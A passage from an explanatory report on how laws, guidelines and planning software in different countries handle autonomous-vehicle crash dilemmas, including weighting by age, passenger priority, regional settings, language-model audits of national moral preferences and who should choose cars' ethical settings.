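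An authority therefore has to judge whether the manufacturer's argument is convincing. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, a co-chair of the drafting group explains that the regulations rely more on these methods than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

The provisions that Sidley quotes from the January draft include no rule for choosing between lives. The car's driving must not cause a collision, and if a collision is unavoidable, the car must "aim to mitigate its severity". It isn't clear whether hitting five people is a more severe collision than hitting one at the same speed. If it is, the requirement would favour swerving towards the one. But by swerving, the car would arguably cause a collision with someone who had been safe.

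An older UN regulation, No. 157 on automated lane keeping, avoids this problem. In Lexploria's copy of the text, the car must prevent a collision if it can do so safely without causing another one. In a dilemma, a car that brakes and stays in its lane meets this requirement, however many people are ahead.

The 2026 regulations leave more room for regional differences in ordinary driving. Cars have to comply with traffic rules and drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human. Under a proposed change to the official guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers would be asked to explain how they apply this standard and to account for "national specificities". A manufacturer might, for instance, compare its car with careful drivers in Japan rather than careful drivers in general. The standard could then reflect how people merge or yield in each country, but common dangerous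 habits shouldn't count, because the human used for comparison has to be careful.

The drafters also considered who counts as a road user. An expert from Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition. Others pointed out that the draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, and some asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. The drafters postponed the decision. The definition could include animals without giving them the same priority as people.

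### China's guidelines

On 23 July 2025 China's science ministry published ethical guidelines for research and development in driving automation. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Technology released Guidelines on Ethics for Driving Automation*, the guidelines came through the AI subcommittee of the national science ethics committee. The requirements vary with the level of automation, from emergency assistance to cars that drive themselves everywhere.

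*New guidelines pave the way for ethical automated driving* (Li, 2025) describes guidelines that prioritise protecting human life, both inside and outside the vehicle. In an unavoidable accident, the system should show high respect for life and actively look for ways to minimise harm. Developers should also document their algorithms and make them accessible so that the public can learn how the cars work.

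"Minimise harm" applies specifically to unavoidable accidents, so it is closer to a maximising objective than anything in the German act, but it doesn't establish that a car may kill one person to save five. Neither Li nor Digital Policy Alert mentions a ban on using age, though fairness is among the general principles.

The guidelines probably aren't legally binding. A February 2024 notice from the science ministry presented the same subcommittee's guidelines on brain–computer interfaces as a reference for researchers and their institutions, and the driving guidelines appear to be the same kind of document. They may still influence companies, since Chinese authorities decide where robotaxis can operate. *Navigating Ethical Course of Driving Automation* (Wang and Liu, 2025) reports that Gong Ke, a member of the subcommittee, said developers "must fully consider the public's values and ethical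 concerns". That could support following Chinese opinion about crashes, but it's a statement of principle and doesn't specify which opinions a company should follow.

### Guidance elsewhere, and places without a rule

International standards offer little help with dilemmas. ISO 39003, *Road traffic safety (RTS)* (2023), gives guidance on ethical considerations for autonomous vehicles. *Sécurité routière*, a catalogue entry from Senegal's standards body, ASN, describes its scope. The standard lists matters to consider when designing a car's decision-making but sets no requirements for what the car should decide. It also applies only to level 5 vehicles, which can drive themselves in all conditions. It therefore doesn't cover today's robotaxis, which are level 4 and operate only in limited areas.

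Some Japanese experts have been more specific. IATSS's *Guidelines for the Disciplined Deployment of Level 4 Automated Driving Vehicles*, which are not law, discuss a case in which a person suddenly runs in front of a car. The car can brake and hit that person, swerve into a wall and endanger its passenger, or swerve onto the pavement and endanger a pedestrian. The guidelines give priority to the passenger and the pedestrian because neither took the risk that the person in the road did. Under the guidelines, the system's creator should not be criminally responsible if the person who ran into the road dies.

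The German commission also cared about who created the danger, but it counted passengers among the people who help create traffic risks, while the Japanese guidelines group them with innocent bystanders. Critics in Europe might say that a car following the Japanese guidelines puts its passenger first. The manufacturer could reply that the car was responding to what the person in the road had done, and would have protected a bystander in the same way.

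The United States has no rule on dilemmas. Kirchmair found none at federal or state level in 2023, and Sidley reported in March 2026 that there was still no federal regulation specifically for automated driving systems. Arizona, for example, requires driverless cars to obey traffic and vehicle safety laws. If the driving system fails, the car must reach a "minimal risk condition", which usually means stopping somewhere safe. That requirement doesn't cover a car that is working properly but has to hit one of two people.

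The table compares these texts. "No rule" means a text neither permits nor forbids the practice. Other laws, such as those on liability or discrimination, could still apply.

| Text | May the car count lives? | May it use age? | May it favour passengers? | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German commission, 2017 | Unsettled | No | Not by sacrificing uninvolved people | No |
| German act, 2021, and decree, 2022 | No rule | No | No | Yes |
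| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | No explicit rule | No | No | Yes, for the uses it covers |
| Chinese guidelines, 2025 | Told to minimise harm, no reported rule on numbers | No reported rule | Told to protect people inside and outside | Probably not |
| UN regulations, 2026 | Told to reduce severity, no reported rule on numbers | No reported rule | No reported rule | Not yet, or only through national law |
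| ISO 39003, 2023 | No rule | No rule | No rule | No |
| United States | No rule | No rule | No rule | Not applicable |

A company that operates in several countries could satisfy all these texts with one rule that ignores age and treats passengers and pedestrians equally. Pony.ai, for example, runs cars in China and Croatia, an EU member. The Chinese guidelines may leave it free to favour children in Guangzhou, but it couldn't get EU approval for a robotaxi that did so in Zagreb.

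### Whether the law should let cars use age

The ban on using age conflicts with one of the strongest preferences in the Moral Machine. Surveys that offered equal treatment as an option gave conflicting results on age, so the number of people who object to the ban is less certain.

People who want to favour children can argue that a child who dies loses more life than an 80-year-old does. Children are also less responsible for running into the road. Kirchmair adds that there is a practical reason to take such preferences seriously, because people need to accept how cars behave. But Kirchmair warns against deriving the law from surveys alone, since small changes to a scenario can reverse people's judgements.

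The main argument for the ban is that people have equal worth however long they have left to live. If the law allows a car to count remaining years, it is hard to justify considering only age, because women live longer than men on average and healthy people live longer than those with a serious illness. The German commission's rule rules out using age, sex or health.

Supporters of an age rule can answer that age is special because everyone is young at some point, whereas most people never change sex and some are ill all their lives. This is a good answer for people born after the rule begins, but not for people who are 80 now. They were children long before driverless cars existed, so the rule would only disadvantage them. It would take decades for everyone affected to have benefited from the rule as a child.

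The ban can also conflict with saving the most lives, because older people are more fragile. In an invented example, a car must hit either a 30-year-old, who would have a 20% chance of dying, or an 80-year-old, who would have a 50% chance. A car that used age to minimise expected deaths would hit the younger person. If the two had 50 and 8 years left to live, a car that minimised expected life-years lost would instead hit the older one, since $0.2 \times 50 = 10$ years is more than $0.5 \times 8 = 4$. A car that ignored age would have no basis for choosing between them, and if it chose at random, it would cause 0.35 expected deaths instead of 0.20.

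The safer reading of the EU provision on vulnerability is that a car may allow for the difference between a pedestrian and a driver, but not between a young pedestrian and an old one. The regulation gives pedestrians and cyclists as its examples of vulnerable road users, which suggests that the provision is about people with no vehicle around them. A manufacturer might cite the provision to justify using fragility, but an estimate of fragility based on age would be hard to distinguish from weighting by a personal characteristic.

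Neither the German act nor the EU regulation stops a car from taking more care where children are likely to be. Their bans apply when the car can't avoid endangering someone's life. The EU regulation also requires cars to anticipate what pedestrians and cyclists might do. So a car can slow down beside a school because children run into the road more often than adults do.

Lower speeds could protect more children than a rule for dilemmas would. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car that needs 12 metres to brake from 50 kilometres an hour needs only about 4.3 metres from 30. If a child runs out 8 metres ahead and the brakes engage instantly, only the slower car stops in time. The lower speed protects an 80-year-old who steps off the same kerb just as well, and it adds 24 seconds to the journey over 500 metres of road.

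## How a car could be given different settings for different places

A company that wants its cars to behave differently in different places, as far as the law allows, has to decide which part of the software changes with location. The table compares four designs. In it, $p_i(a)$ is the probability that path $a$ kills person $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight the software gives that person.

| Design | Which path the car takes | What changes with the place |
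|---|---|---|
| One rule everywhere | The one with the lowest total of $p_i(a)$ | Only traffic rules and predictions |
| Regional weights | The one with the lowest total of $w_i\,p_i(a)$ | The weights |
| Universal constraints, local weights | The one with the lowest total of $w_i\,p_i(a)$ among paths that break no constraint | The weights, but not the constraints |
| Learned behaviour | The one that a neural network scores best | The driving data behind the network |

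### One child or two older people

Suppose a car can take only two paths. Path 1 gives a child a 50% risk of death, and path 2 gives two older people a 30% risk each. If the rule is to minimize expected deaths in every country, the car always takes path 1, because it has 0.5 expected deaths and path 2 has 0.6.

With regional weights, the score for path 1 is 0.5 multiplied by the child's weight $w$. The car switches to path 2 when:

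$$0.5\,w > 0.6, \quad \text{so} \quad w > 1.2$$

In a region that gives children a weight of 1.1, path 1 scores 0.55 and the car still takes it. In a region that uses a weight of 1.5, path 1 scores 0.75 and the car takes path 2. A ban on using age, like those in Germany and the EU, overrides the regional weights and resets them to 1, so the car takes path 1 in both regions.

Each time the higher weight changes the car's path, it adds 0.1 expected deaths, or one extra death in every ten such crashes. It changes the path only in close cases. Cars in both regions would take path 2 if the older people faced a 20% risk each, and path 1 if they faced 40% each.

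Regional weights work only if the company knows the right number, and the Moral Machine's results can't be used to find it because they don't measure how many older people participants would sacrifice to save one child. Even a better survey might not be precise enough. If the car's choice changed at a weight of 1.2, a regional estimate of 1.25, give or take 0.1, wouldn't be enough for the company to tell which path people there wanted.

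Using one rule everywhere avoids this problem, but it overrules residents who would knowingly accept the extra deaths, and any mistake in the rule affects every country at once. The rule also still needs local facts, because a formula that predicts injuries from American crashes may be wrong in a country where most people ride scooters.

### When the car isn't sure who is a child

A car's sensors can't read people's ages, so its software has to estimate the probability $q$ that the person on path 1 is a child. In the region that uses 1.5, that person's average weight is:

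$$1.5\,q + 1\,(1-q) = 1 + 0.5\,q$$

The car takes path 2 only if path 1's score, $0.5\,(1 + 0.5\,q)$, is more than 0.6, which requires $q$ to be above 40%. At 39%, path 1 scores 0.5975, so the car takes it. At 41%, path 1 scores 0.6025, so the car takes path 2 and endangers the two older people instead.

A higher weight lets the car act on weaker evidence. If a region gave children a weight of 3, a 10% chance that the person was a child would be enough to make the two paths rank equally. Cars in the regions that gave children the most weight would therefore often protect short adults and put other people at greater risk. In the region that uses 1.1, the car wouldn't change its path even if it were certain that the person was a child.

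The calculation also assumes the car has identified the two people on path 2 with certainty. If each of them had a 10% chance of being a child, $q$ would have to be above 52%.

Planning software repeats its choice many times a second, so an estimate that hovered around a 40% threshold could make the car start to swerve and then steer back, which might be worse than following either path. A developer can prevent this by making the car keep to its path unless another is better by a clear margin, which someone also has to choose.

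### A planner with adjustable ethical weights

Geisslinger and colleagues built a planner in Munich that doesn't use age but shows how adjustable ethical weights can work in real code. It measures risk as $R = p \times H$, where $p$ is the probability of a collision and $H$ is the harm the collision would do.

To estimate harm, the planner first calculates the speed $u$ at which the two parties, A and B, would meet:

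$$u = \sqrt{(v_A - v_B\cos\alpha)^2 + (v_B\sin\alpha)^2}$$

Here $v_A$ and $v_B$ are their speeds and $\alpha$ is the angle between their directions of travel. A crash changes the lighter party's speed more, so the planner divides $u$ between them according to their masses, $m_A$ and $m_B$. For party A, the change in speed is:

$$\Delta v_A = u \times \frac{m_B}{m_A + m_B}$$

If a 1,500-kilogram car hits a stationary 75-kilogram pedestrian at 50 kilometres an hour, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 48 kilometres an hour and the car's by about 2.

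A second formula turns the change in speed into harm between 0 and 1:

$$H = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}, \quad \text{where } z = c_1\,\Delta v + c_{\text{area}} - c_0$$

This is an S-shaped curve, so harm rises slowly at low speeds, then rises steeply, then levels off near 1. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the three constants to the frequency of serious injuries in American crash records, with one curve for people in vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists. The constant $c_{\text{area}}$ depends on which part of the vehicle is struck.

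Each road user's risk changes from moment to moment along a path, and the planner keeps the highest value. It then sorts the paths into four levels of validity, partly according to the maximum acceptable risk, and compares costs only within the best level available. In simplified notation, the part of the cost that concerns risk is:

$$J = w_B\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (1 - r_i)\,R_i \;+\; w_E\,E \;+\; w_M\,M^{\gamma}$$

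The formula combines four principles, and the limit on acceptable risk is the fifth:

- **Lowest total risk.** The first term averages the risk to all $n$ road users. Geisslinger and colleagues call this the Bayes principle.
- **Responsibility.** $r_i$ reduces the weight of a road user who helped create the danger. It can be anything from 0 up to, but not including, 1, so the planner never ignores anyone completely.
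- **Equality.** $E$ is the average difference in risk between each pair of road users.
- **Protecting the worst-off.** $M$ is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer on the path, however unlikely it is. The exponent $\gamma$ is at least 1 and reduces the influence of smaller harms.

To assign responsibility, the planner calculates the area each road user could reach without breaking a traffic rule. If a predicted collision lies outside a road user's area, that road user may have broken a rule and can receive a higher responsibility value, $r_i$. Geisslinger and colleagues do not specify how much each kind of violation should count.

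The first term is similar to expected deaths, but it also includes injuries and counts each vehicle once, however many people are inside. A full bus therefore gets no more weight than a car with only a driver. A developer who wanted to protect the most people would have to add the number of occupants to the formula.

### What the weights do

Regions could use different weights in this formula without treating anyone differently because of age or sex. Suppose path A gives a cyclist a risk of 5 in a thousand and the car's passenger a risk of 1, while path B gives each of them a risk of 4. Nobody has broken a rule, and the worst possible harm is the same on both paths, so only average risk and equality matter:

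| | Path A | Path B | Path taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 3 | 4 | |
| Difference in risk | 4 | 0 | |
| Cost with $w_B = 1$, $w_E = 1$ | 3 + 4 = 7 | 4 + 0 = 4 | B |
| Cost with $w_B = 1$, $w_E = 0.1$ | 3 + 0.4 = 3.4 | 4 + 0 = 4 | A |

A car could defensibly be set to share the danger in a region where people cared a lot about equality, and to leave most of it with the cyclist in a region where people cared mainly about total risk.

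The equality term can also make the car choose a path that is worse for someone and better for nobody. Suppose the only options are path A and path C, which gives both people a risk of 5. Path C is worse for the passenger and no better for the cyclist. But with equal weights, path C has the lower score, 5 against 7 for path A, so the car takes it. With two people, this can happen whenever $w_E$ is more than half of $w_B$. Philosophers call this levelling down. A developer could prevent it by first discarding any path that is worse for someone and better for nobody.

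Geisslinger and colleagues tested the ethical planner, with equal weights for all the principles, in 2,000 simulated scenarios from places including the United States, Europe and China. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. Because most risks were close to zero, they looked at the 100 highest values for each group of road users. The ethical and selfish planners both reduced risk for everyone compared with the standard one. The car faced about as much risk with the ethical planner as with the selfish one, but pedestrians, cyclists and other road users faced much less.

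The simulated crashes gave weaker support. Total harm to road users outside the car was about the same with the ethical planner as with the selfish one, though there were few crashes to compare. The other road users followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car, so the researchers left responsibility out of the test. They tried only one set of weights, so the results can't show how much changing the weights between countries would affect anyone's safety.

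### Later versions of the planner

Others have since changed several parts of this design. *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (2023) replaces the network that predicts where road users will go. In the dissertation *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems* (2024), Poszler, one of the planner's creators, proposes another decision model and lists the value-laden terms that engineers would still have to define.

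*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* reports a published objection that some of the Munich planner's principles can directly conflict, as in the example of path C. It also makes its own criticism, that the planner estimates risk only from the car's point of view. The planner may have an exact path for a car overtaking in another driver's blind spot, but the other driver doesn't know that path and may move into it.

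The researchers therefore built a planner that also estimates how uncertain others are about the car's next move. In one simulated merge, the car took a narrow gap when other drivers could predict its moves well and waited for a larger one when they couldn't. Across 683 scenarios, the planner exposed the car to 7% to 9% more risk than a selfish planner did, and every other road user to 8% to 22% less. But the researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, because models that could estimate it are still at an early stage.

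Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, used the Munich harm formula and three of its principles to train a neural network by trial and error. The network earned rewards for making progress and had to keep its total ethical penalty under a limit. They trained it on 1,300 traffic scenes Waymo recorded in American cities and tested it on 75 others. Under the strictest limit, the ethical version's average risk score for other road users was 0.071, compared with 0.099 for a selfish version and 0.398 for a network trained without any penalty for risk. The ethical version also had the lowest risk for the car itself, except under the loosest limit, where the selfish version did slightly better. Scores varied so much between scenes that the gap between the ethical and selfish versions is uncertain.

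Li and Okhrin write that their ethical cost function treats all road users equally and that developers could add more weight for pedestrians and cyclists. But their reward function already subtracts 15 points for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist and only 10 for hitting a vehicle. This is a reasonable choice, but someone who checked only the cost function would miss one of the system's moral weights.

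### Local weights inside universal constraints

The third design is meant to keep some rules the same everywhere. The car first discards every path that breaks a universal constraint, then uses local weights to choose among the rest. If every path breaks a constraint, as may happen in a crash dilemma, the software needs a ranking of the constraints or a separate rule for emergencies.

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a related system that nuTonomy used in its driverless cars. Each rule in a "rulebook" measures how badly a path violates it, and the rules are ranked by priority. The car compares paths on the most important rule first and moves down the list only to break ties. A company could write one international rulebook and add regional rules below it. Censi and colleagues prove that adding a rule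 at the bottom never reverses a choice that the rules above it have settled.

This is a strong guarantee, but it can leave local rules with almost no effect. If the top rule is to minimise expected deaths, the car in the example of the child compares 0.5 with 0.6 and takes path 1 without reaching any local rule about children. Two paths rarely have exactly the same risk, so local rules will rarely affect the choice unless the software treats small differences, or all risks below some limit, as ties.

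Even a "universal" safety constraint requires someone to judge how much danger is tolerable. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) ranks the same paths with several measures of risk, including the average outcome and the worst case, and concludes that no path is best under all of them. One setting might allow a path with a collision probability of up to 1 in 1,000, while a worst-case measure would count the same path as a serious violation.

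The order of the rules can matter as much as their weights. In one of Censi and colleagues' experiments, a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second suddenly detects two vehicles about 12 metres ahead, one of them coming the wrong way in its own lane, and can't avoid hitting one of them. When all collisions count equally, the car swerves into the opposite lane, where it has more room to slow down before impact. When avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault takes priority over avoiding those caused by others, as it would in a region that put legal blame first, the car stays in its lane and hits the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed.

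Censi and colleagues also suggest learning some lower-ranked rules from local driving, such as how much room to leave around an obstacle. They argue that the higher-ranked safety rules would protect people even if the data were bad. That protection depends on what the safety rules cover. If the top rule only forbids collisions, a car could learn to pass cyclists as closely as local drivers do, and it would not break the rule until a cyclist wobbled and the car hit them.

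A developer can also get round a constraint by accident. For example, software that is banned from using age would still favour children if it gave extra weight to people shorter than 1.4 metres. Testers could check for this by replacing a child with an adult in a simulated crash, keeping position, movement and probability of death the same, and seeing whether the car takes the same path.

### Learning local behaviour from data

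In the fourth design, engineers train a neural network on driving from many places, and it picks up local behaviour from the examples without anyone writing down a regional weight. The British company Wayve works this way. According to the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International, its system performed nearly as well in the United States as in Britain after training on 500 hours of American data, collected over eight weeks. Training on British, American and German data together worked better in each country than training on local data alone. UKTN's *Wayve brings embodied AI driving to Japan* (2025) reports that Wayve completed its first drives in Japan on the first day, without maps or re-engineering. Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, an investor in Wayve, says the system has driven in more than 500 cities without city-specific tuning.

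These claims come from the company and its backers and concern driving skill. They suggest that a network can quickly learn local road signs and merging habits, but the driving data can hardly teach it what to do in a dilemma. At an average of 30 miles an hour, 500 hours of driving covers 15,000 miles. If dilemmas came up twice in 270 million miles, the chance that the data included even one would be about 1 in 9,000. In a dilemma, the network would extrapolate from ordinary driving, and its developers might not know how it would do so until a crash happened.

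Sharing data between countries is another problem, because a network trained on data from British drivers to improve its driving in Germany may also pick up British habits about who should wait for whom. Engineers can give the network the country as an input, but they would have to test whether this changes its behaviour in the right way.

Another approach is to have a language model read the local rules. *Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that takes the car's current plan, a description of the scene and the local driver's handbook, finds the relevant passages and uses GPT-4 to revise the plan. For example, if a car planned to turn right on red, which is normal in San Francisco, the system would find that New York City forbids it. The researchers also trained a planner on driving in Singapore and tested it in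 Boston, where the system's advice brought the planner's paths closer to those of human drivers.

In 70% of the answers to a small survey, respondents judged that the system's instructions strictly followed local law, which is too low a rate for a driverless car. The method is also better suited to laws than to moral norms, because driver's handbooks don't cover how to weigh a child's safety against that of older people. A company that used a language model to fill that gap would be relying on what the model had learned about the country's morality.

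### Do language models know national moral preferences?

In *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2023) gave each of four models up to 50,000 written crash dilemmas. Most chose to save humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, as people did, but their preferences were often more extreme. GPT-4, for example, favoured humans, larger groups and people who obeyed the law more strongly than human participants had. PaLM 2 slightly favoured saving fewer people, but when asked to explain its choices, it often gave the reason that fewer people would die. Such a model's explanation is therefore poor evidence of how it chose. Takemoto compared the models only with worldwide averages, so the experiment couldn't show whether they had learned how moral preferences differ between countries.

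Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, compared countries' moral views, though not on driving. They asked about 20 models how acceptable people in each country find things like divorce, tax evasion and political violence, and compared the answers with two international surveys. GPT-4o's ratings had correlations of 0.50 and 0.62 with the surveys, while the largest version of Llama 2 had negative correlations. But these figures combine all countries and topics. Because people nearly everywhere accept divorce more readily than theft, a model could score well by reproducing that shared pattern, even if its ratings didn't reflect how countries differ.

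In their 2026 audit, Ng and Kasneci tested national differences more directly. They wrote nine situations in which a robot has to choose whom to help first, such as three wheelchair users or one during a hotel evacuation. Each choice was between a larger and a smaller group, a younger and an older person, or a higher-status and a lower-status person. They gave the situations to four models in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish, to represent the United States, China, Japan and Mexico. They used four styles of instruction and repeated each combination 100 times, for a total of 57,600 decisions.

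For every pair of countries, Ng and Kasneci checked whether a model favoured, for example, the young more often in the country where Moral Machine participants had favoured them more. They summarised the results as Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the model always ranks the countries correctly, −1 if it always reverses them and about 0 if the two rankings have no overall relationship. Tau was 0.086, and the best model, Mistral Large, scored 0.315.

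The models often gave the same answer regardless of country. In 48% of the results on group size, the countries' ranking had no net effect on the models' choices, usually because they chose the larger group every time. Their choices about status depended heavily on the situation. In 9 of 16 combinations of country and instruction, GPT-4o always chose a homeless patient over a chief executive for a rehabilitation session. In 14 of 16, it always chose a celebrity over an ordinary traveller for a ticket rebooking.

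Telling a model which country it was in made no overall difference, and also asking it to reason step by step made the ranking slightly worse than chance. Adding written examples of local tendencies raised the rank correlation (tau) to 0.319, but the researchers had written those examples to match each country's Moral Machine results, so the prompts already contained part of the answer. Even with the examples, the models tracked national differences in the preference for saving the larger group less well than before.

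The audit is limited because it used only one situation for each combination of setting and dilemma, always listed the larger, younger or higher-status option first, and assumed that preferences about fatal crashes also apply to robots that hand out help. By late 2026, all four models were also well behind the best available, and newer models may do better.

The results don't transfer directly to a network like Wayve's, which learns from driving rather than text. But they are a reason not to assume that a system trained on data from many countries will apply the right norm in each. A company could use the same method, running one simulated scene with only the country changed and checking whether and how the car's path changes. It would also have to decide which changes it wanted, because a car that accurately reproduced a country's preference for high-status people would still be discriminating.

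### Crossing a border

A robotaxi that stays in one city never has to change its setting, but private cars and lorries often cross borders. Simple software could check the car's position on a map and load that region's setting. But satellite positioning can be several metres out, and some roads run along a border, so the car might switch back and forth. It should change its setting only once it is clearly inside the new region, and never during an emergency. Waiting would briefly apply one country's rule to people in another, but changing the setting halfway through a swerve would be more dangerous.

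A visiting car also needs the local setting before it arrives. It could store the settings for every region or download them on the way, and it needs a default in case a file is missing or out of date. Suppose the default gives everyone a weight of 1. In the region that gives children a weight of 1.5, a visiting car using this default would take path 1 in the earlier example while local cars took path 2, and pedestrians could not tell the cars apart.

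Every additional setting also needs testing. A company with different settings for 40 regions would have to test 40 versions of its cars' behaviour in emergencies, and the switch between each pair of neighbouring regions. If the constraints were the same in every region, the company could reuse the tests for them.

### When two cars follow different rules

Two cars with different settings can crash when either setting, used in both cars, would have prevented it. Suppose they meet on a narrow mountain road, too late to stop. Car X is going downhill with two people inside, and car Y is going uphill with one. If neither leaves the road, each of the three people faces a 60% risk of death. If one car steers off the road, each of its occupants faces a 20% risk and the people in the other car are safe.

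Car X follows a rule that the car with fewer people should leave the road, so it expects Y to go. Car Y follows a rule that the car going downhill should give way, so it expects X to go:

| Rules | What happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Both follow X's rule | Y leaves the road | 0.2 |
| Both follow Y's rule | X leaves the road | 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 |
| Each follows its own rule | Neither leaves the road | 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 |

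One rule is slightly better than the other, but either is far better than a mixture. A local setting that also applies to visiting cars therefore avoids a mixture just as well as a worldwide rule does.

Human drivers won't reliably follow either rule, so each car also has to monitor what the other vehicle does. If X detects that Y is holding its course, X can leave the road. Both cars might leave the road at the same time, but expected deaths would still be 0.6 instead of 1.8.

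## Who should choose the local settings

Where the law leaves a setting open, the choice could fall to the car's owner, its manufacturer, a regulator, local voters, or a group of citizens who study the question first. They wouldn't all choose the same setting, and under some of these options, people who walk past the cars every day but never ride in one would have no say.

### Owners and the ethical knob

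*The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) proposes letting the passenger decide, using a knob with three main positions. The car puts other people's lives first in altruist mode, puts the passenger's life first in egoist mode, and causes as few deaths as possible in impartial mode.

Contissa and colleagues later described a version that passengers can set anywhere between the extremes. Let $y$ be the weight of the passenger's life, so that a pedestrian's life has a weight of $1-y$. If $p_s$ is the probability that swerving kills the passenger and $p_c$ the probability that staying on course kills the pedestrian, the car swerves when:

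$$y\,p_s < (1-y)\,p_c$$

In one of their examples, swerving gives the passenger a 10% risk of death, while staying on course is certain to kill the pedestrian. If the passenger sets $y$ at 60%, the weighted risks are 0.06 for the passenger and 0.40 for the pedestrian, so the car swerves. At 95%, they are 0.095 and 0.05, so the car stays on course and kills the pedestrian. The result changes at about 91%, where the passenger values their own life ten times as highly as the pedestrian's.

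The knob is partly an answer to a legal problem. A human driver who can survive only by killing someone else may have a defence of necessity. Contissa and colleagues compare this driver to a climber who cuts the rope to a companion because it is about to snap under both of them. A programmer is in no such danger and might not have that defence. A passenger's life is at stake, but the passenger, like the programmer, sets the knob before any emergency. Contissa and colleagues leave open whether someone who chose the egoist setting should escape liability.

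The argument for letting owners choose is that people should control decisions about their own lives. But the choice also affects whether pedestrians live, and they have no say in it. Owners may also choose badly. Bracanović's *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* cites a poll in which 64% of participants said they would sacrifice a child to save themselves.

Letting owners choose the settings also suits private cars better than robotaxis. A robotaxi belongs to the company, so the company would choose the settings unless it let passengers choose them for each ride.

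### Why individual choice can make everyone less safe

In 2017, the ethicists Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued that letting people choose would create a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone ends up worse off by doing what is best for themselves. As Bracanović explains, they expected even people who started with a moral setting to abandon it once they realised that selfish owners were taking advantage of them.

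An invented example shows how this works. A country of 10 million people has one crash a year in which a car must kill either its only passenger or five pedestrians. Everyone owns a car, and everyone is equally likely to be any of the six people. An owner therefore has a 1 in 10 million chance each year of being the passenger and a 5 in 10 million chance of being one of the pedestrians. The table gives the owner's yearly risk of dying in such a crash, in chances per 10 million:

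| | All other cars save the most people | All other cars protect their passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's car saves the most people | 1 | 6 |
| Owner's car protects its passenger | 0 | 5 |

An owner is safer in a car that protects its passenger, whatever other owners choose. But if every owner chooses such a car, each faces a risk of 5 instead of 1.

Gogoll and Müller concluded that the government should prescribe one setting for all cars, through an industry standard that binds manufacturers. They summed up the setting as "Minimize the harm for all people affected!" They argued from self-interest that each owner would be safer under this rule than if owners chose their own settings. This argument is weaker for someone who drives everywhere and hardly ever walks.

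People without a car have even more reason to want a mandatory setting. In the example, their risk is 0 if every car saves the most people. If every car protects its passengers, their risk is more than 5 because they spend more time on foot, and they can't reduce it by changing a setting of their own.

Making selfish settings more expensive could be an alternative to a mandatory setting. Contissa and colleagues simulated a population of 1,000 cars whose knobs started in random positions and changed with experience over 1,000 rounds. The population quickly became egoistic when selfish choices cost little, for example in insurance premiums or fines, but became altruistic when they cost a lot.

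In the example, the selfish setting reduces its owner's yearly risk of death by only 1 in 10 million. Someone who would pay £2 a year to avoid a 1 in a million risk should value that reduction at 20 pence, so a surcharge of 50 pence a year should be enough to deter them. It probably wouldn't be, because people choosing a setting imagine the crash without considering how unlikely it is. A surcharge high enough to deter them would restrict the selfish setting to those who could afford it.

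The EU has settled part of this question by forbidding cars to favour their passengers. A knob that ran only from impartial to altruist would seem legal there, and it would avoid the prisoner's dilemma because owners could not make themselves safer by putting pedestrians at greater risk. But an owner who chose the altruist setting might also be making that choice for children in the car.

### What people in the UK and Japan would buy

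A mandatory setting saves lives only if people still use the cars. *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* tested this in online surveys of 186 people in the UK and 346 in Japan in 2021 and early 2022. The surveys described one rule that always saved the most people, one that always saved the pedestrians and one that always saved the car's occupants. They also offered a random choice.

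They asked which rule all cars should follow if every car had the same one. In the UK, 55.3% chose saving the most people. In Japan, 54.6% chose saving pedestrians. When participants could pick a rule for a car they were buying, they answered as follows:

| Rule for their own car | UK | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Save the most people | 45.7% | 24.6% |
| Save pedestrians | 23.4% | 56.9% |
| Save occupants | 23.4% | 15.6% |

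In the UK, support for saving the most people was about 10 percentage points lower when people answered as buyers than when they chose a rule for everyone. In Japan, support for saving pedestrians hardly changed. The UK gap is much smaller than the one Bonnefon and colleagues found in the United States.

It grew when participants thought about their families. If a young relative would often ride in the car, 57% in the UK and 40.2% in Japan would buy one that saved its occupants. If the relative would often be a pedestrian, 50% in the UK and 74.3% in Japan would buy a car that saved pedestrians. Many of the same people gave both answers, so a company that asked only one of these questions could easily mistake a worry about relatives for a national norm.

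The researchers also had participants choose repeatedly between two cars with different rules and prices, from £15,000 to £23,000. They estimated that UK participants would need a discount of about £10,700 to choose a car that saved pedestrians over one that saved the most people, while Japanese participants would pay about £4,180 extra for the car that saved pedestrians. The direction of this difference is probably more reliable than its size, since no two cars differed in price by more than £8,000.

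The Japanese preference could reflect communitarian values, but the researchers also mention low car ownership and recent news coverage of elderly drivers hitting pedestrians as possible explanations. A preference that came from news coverage might fade within a few years. Both samples were made up of easily recruited people who had signed up for paid online work, so they may not represent either country. The Moral Machine found hardly any difference on this point between its Western and Eastern clusters.

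Before participants read about the three rules, 74% in the UK and 82% in Japan said they were likely to buy a driverless car. That fell to 47% in the UK if every car had to save its occupants, and to 60% in Japan if every car had to save pedestrians. The researchers concluded that letting buyers choose would sell the most cars and therefore probably save the most lives.

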